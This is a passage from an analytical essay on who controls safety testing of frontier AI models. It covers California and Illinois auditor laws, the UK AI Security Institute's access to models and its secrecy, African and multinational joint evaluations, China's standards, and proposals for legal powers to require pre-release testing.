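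People who know enough to advise on that checking are in demand at both AI companies and government agencies. Since finishing work on the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, to which developers must report serious safety incidents under SB 53.

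SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how far those assessors were involved. It doesn't require an independent audit, and developers choose the assessors, judge their qualifications and set their pay. Readers of the report can learn that an assessor took part but may have no good way to judge whether it was suitable.

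AB 1405, one of two California bills from 2025 that dealt with qualifications, proposed a public register on which AI auditors would enrol before doing audits that state law requires, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register makes it easier to identify auditors and notice complaints about them, but it doesn't by itself prove their skill or change who pays them.

As first introduced, SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been optional, but developers that obtained it would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. If the attorney general had approved several organisations, a developer could have chosen the one it expected to be most lenient, and an organisation known for strictness might have had few clients.

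An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to have independent audits from 2028, whereas SB 53 lets them go without. But a company that must commission an audit normally still chooses and pays the auditor. A state could keep the Illinois requirement, set up a register of auditors like the one in AB 1405, and have an official choose an auditor from it for each developer. The state would first need enough qualified auditors for the official to have a choice.

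## How much influence do other governments have over safety testing?

American officials could freeze Anthropic's models in June because Anthropic has to obey American export law. Most governments have no frontier developer under their control. They can hire people who know how to test a model, but the model belongs to a company in another country. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.)

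The United Kingdom has invested the most in overcoming this problem. Its AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023, is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models, according to Reid. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion.

### How Britain gets the models

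The institute can't legally compel a company to share a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. In return, its staff tell companies about the flaws they find, which the companies then try to fix. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute can also draw on secret knowledge. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these require very sensitive information.

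In April 2026 this exchange seemed to be working well. Anthropic announced its model Mythos but didn't release it to the public. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

Five months later the institute lost its early access to new models. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. The interruption was close to a natural experiment, because it removed the institute's access but left its staff, budget and reputation unchanged. A list of the tests the institute had to delay or drop in those weeks would show how much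 its influence depends on access alone.

It is also unclear how much the institute learns about the models it does receive. The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but don't share the records.

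Evaluators' dependence on goodwill may affect what they test as well as when. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that many evaluators thought current practices suited companies better than they suited regulators or the public.

### What the institute may publish

The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said in an early statement of its methods that it would publish only some of its results. It would withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. It also said that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for companies' release decisions. A review of the institute's first year added that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

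The AI Security Institute published its first overview of its testing in December 2025, after two years of testing models. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the institute also shares its findings with companies, national security agencies and foreign governments.

There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a full account of how to get an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot would help people who want to make a weapon. But it makes the institute's influence hard to measure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but the public can't tell how many the companies fixed or whether any finding delayed a release. The institute could report, for example, that it found 40 flaws in a model and that the company fixed 35 before release. That would show how seriously the company took the findings without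 revealing how to exploit the remaining flaws.

### What the change of name left out

In its first months, the institute tested whether a language model gave biased career advice. When a teenager interested in French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomacy 13% of the time and becoming a historian 74%.

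In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would have a new team on criminal misuse. The science secretary, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is partly fair, because most of the early work concerned weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems. But the institute had also named societal impacts as an area of work and said it would build on the bias study.

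Kyle said that other government programmes dealt with bias, including one that funds new ways to reduce it, but he didn't describe any of them as testing unreleased models. They may therefore get access to a new model only once it is public. The institute has the access needed to check a model for bias before release, but it no longer focuses on bias.

The change narrowed only some of the institute's work. It still studies how AI influences people's opinions, and the minister told it to test models from any country, whether open or closed. There is no sign that developers asked for the new name, but the same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. The government now hoped to benefit from a company whose models it was testing.

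### More money, and a laboratory that runs on credits

On 24 October 2026 the government announced about £600 million of spending, mostly on defences against AI threats. This included an extra £120 million for the institute, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The extra money equals nearly two years of the institute's stated budget and can pay for more staff and repeated tests, but it wouldn't have shortened the 17 days without new models.

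The package also created an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in pledges from two developers. The pledges are largely in kind, according to the government's description, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. OpenAI promised £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models.

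Credits are probably worth less than their headline value. If a company spends 40 pence providing something it sells for £1, £100 million of credits costs it £40 million. The lab also can't spend one company's model credits on a rival's model or on a biologist's salary.

The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from the AI Security Institute. It will start by using AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine development, not by testing whether models are dangerous. The companies therefore gain less influence over safety testing than if they had given to the institute. But the lab will also study biological threats that AI makes worse, so it might one day have to report that a donor's model helped cause one. A minister considering strict rules for OpenAI or Anthropic would also have to think about whether the lab could manage without their support.

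### The tools other evaluators use

Britain also influences testing through Inspect, the institute's free software framework for running evaluations. This influence doesn't depend on early access to models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard. The software used to run an evaluation can change a model's score considerably, so whoever maintains a common framework has some influence over tests they take no part in. But users choose their own tasks, and they can change the software or stop using it.

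### Who controls evaluations in Africa?

Britain depends on companies for models, and some governments also depend on others to run the tests. Adan and colleagues studied this dependence in twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI institutes. For each evaluation, they asked who had authority over its design and who had authority over the infrastructure it ran on, which gives four possible arrangements.

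| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls what it runs on | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with local input | Outsiders | Four African projects |
| Dependent innovation | The local team | Outsiders, or the project ran no models | Five African projects |
| Constrained independence | The local team | The local team, at least partly | Three African projects |
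| Execution without design | Others | The team runs the tests itself | Only in joint testing, for example the EU AI Office |

A Spanish study of AI for reading ultrasound scans is an example of extractive collaboration. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images. Researchers in Spain did the training and analysis on a single consumer graphics card. The price of hardware therefore did not keep the African hospitals out of the analysis, though they may have lacked people with the right skills.

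In the dependent projects, African teams wrote the tests but relied on companies to run them. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, created a benchmark called Uhura by translating two English tests into six African languages. Masakhane tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, where several of the benchmark's co-authors worked. The team published independently, but the companies could have withdrawn its access.

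Two teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda ran its speech recognition study with about 20 hours of GPU time, which a foundation paid for. South African universities built a collection of more than 115,000 tweets with their own computers, some rented cloud services and volunteers. Both projects were cheap, but neither tested the safety of a frontier model. None of the twelve projects documented access to an unreleased model, so their evidence would have come too late to affect a release.

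In the projects Adan and colleagues studied, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. This is partly a matter of definition, and the evidence is also limited. They searched only public documents and found twelve projects that met their criteria among more than 200 candidate sources.

Some of the classifications are debatable too. The study counts credits from a provider as partial control of infrastructure, and it applies this rule to Lelapa AI, a South African company that used Microsoft credits. Yet it classifies three Masakhane benchmarks that also ran on credits as wholly dependent on outsiders. The difference may be that Lelapa trained and owned the model it tested. Counting the three benchmarks as partial would move them into the constrained group and make it the largest, although they would still be only partly independent.

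### Who runs the models in a joint test?

The joint tests show whether richer countries divide up authority in the same way. The network of institutes now called NAAIMES had ten members. Nine took part in all three tests and the United States took part in the first two, which gives 29 records of an institute taking part in a test. Seven of these don't specify what the institute did, because the report on the first test names only its three leaders and says the others gave "input".

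In eight of the remaining 22 records, an institute led a test or part of one, and each time it also ran models. Institutes ran models in only five of the 14 records where they weren't leading. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in every test, as did the United States in the first test and Japan in the second.

Kenya, the only African member, took on more of the design over time. In the second test, in February 2025, it judged models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. Singapore ran the models, wrote the guide for judging answers and built the software that calculated the scores. In the third test, in July 2025, Kenya created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Among the institutes that weren't leading the test, only Kenya's and France's contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and set the scoring, and there is no record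 that Kenya ran a model in any of the tests.

National wealth alone does not seem to explain which members ran models. Kenya was the network's only lower-middle-income member, but there is no record that Canada ran a model either. Canada translated prompts, judged answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Kenya contributed more to the design than Canada did. The roles of other rich members also changed between tests. Japan ran models in the second test but not in the third, while France and South Korea did the reverse.

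The Canadian case shows that wealth isn't enough to get a country a role in running the models. Wealth may still matter, since eight of the nine richer members ran a model at least once, but one poor member is too few to show the effect of poverty. The way the organisers divided the work probably explains much of the pattern. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models, because public reports describe who did what but not who asked to do it. A country might also sensibly prefer to contribute the languages that only its own staff could check.

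The distinction matters because whoever runs and scores a test can correct it. In the third test, automated scores disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which AI model was used as the judge. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers could notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the automated judge. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, wasn't a member.

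In the second test, automated judges disagreed with humans most often about Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan helped lead that test and ran models itself. Automated judges therefore do not always work worst for the least powerful members.

### China's pass mark and its proposed global body

Unlike Britain and Kenya, China has its own frontier developers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models. Foreign institutes can test these without permission, so the developers give up the control over access that OpenAI keeps. China also has a national AI institute, according to The New York Times, but it isn't one of the ten members that Adan and colleagues studied.

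Chinese standards committees have set a pass mark, which most Western ones avoid doing. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published basic security requirements for generative AI services, which later became the basis of a national standard. They include a manual check of a model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including discrimination and content that violates "core socialist values".

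A Chinese developer therefore doesn't choose the limit for this test, although it can run the test itself. The rule combines censorship with safety, and a single percentage is a crude measure of danger. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, whether those answers were mildly offensive or explained how to make a weapon.

China also wants more influence over international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to help countries coordinate their governance rules and technical standards. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the same time, the Chinese government supported a central role for the United Nations and promised to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

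America's AI Action Plan, which the White House had published three days earlier, instead called for the United States to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, to work with its allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Hassabis's later proposal would likewise start with a federally supervised American standards body, which other countries might then work with.

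The Chinese plan formally offers Kenya more than the American ones do, but Kenya was already a member of NAAIMES and still didn't run the models. Joining the new Shanghai organisation would change little unless members could also run tests and decide how to score them. China would have the advantage of being the host and having its own frontier developers. It can also influence standards through ISO and IEC, where it led work on the data quality standard that its market regulator says the EU has adopted.

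### Compute, legal access or leadership?

More public compute would help most in countries that have staff but no compute of their own. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no dedicated compute. With its own compute, the institute could repeat its fraud tasks on each new open-weight model. More compute would help Britain less because it already has plenty, and it would not let either country test an unreleased model that a company refused to share.

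Letting each member lead part of every joint test would probably help Kenya and Canada most, and would be relatively cheap. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one kind of harm or group of tasks, including the measures and scoring, and receive model access and compute directly. Access shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since the multilingual part of the second test used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which any member with suitable machines could have run. However, ten leaders might produce ten scoring rules and results that nobody could compare. Members could avoid this by agreeing on a few common rules and taking turns to lead.

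Leading a joint test wouldn't give a country much influence over releases, however, because the tests that used open-weight models began after those models were public. To affect a decision about a model like Astra, a government needs access before its release, and only a law could guarantee that access.

By late 2026, several governments were moving toward requiring AI companies to allow outside testing. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October the British government proposed a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November the Commons committee recommended statutory powers of access and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety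 and Security Bill*. Australia announced that frontier companies wishing to operate there would have to allow independent evaluation, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hadn't yet published a draft law or said which models it would cover.

A law like this has force because a developer that refused the test would lose its Australian customers. The developer might accept that loss if Australia accounted for a small share of its sales. It could also release a model in the United States first and let Australia test it afterwards. The later test would protect Australians from some risks, but not from a foreign criminal who used the model to attack an Australian hospital.

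A legal right of access could also conflict with American policy. Suppose a British law required OpenAI to hand over a model 20 working days before its release in Britain, and the White House again asked the company to wait. OpenAI could cite the British law in response to a request, but it couldn't do much if American officials imposed an export control, as they did with Anthropic. It would then most likely delay the British release, which would put pressure on British ministers as well as on OpenAI.

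Countries would have more leverage if they made the same demand together. In December Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, whose principles include letting independent experts check how developers manage risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. If enough countries made access for testing a condition of entering their markets, a developer could no longer avoid the test by giving up one small market. But the United States and China both belong to the G20, so the governments with the most power over frontier developers would also help decide how strict the compact was.
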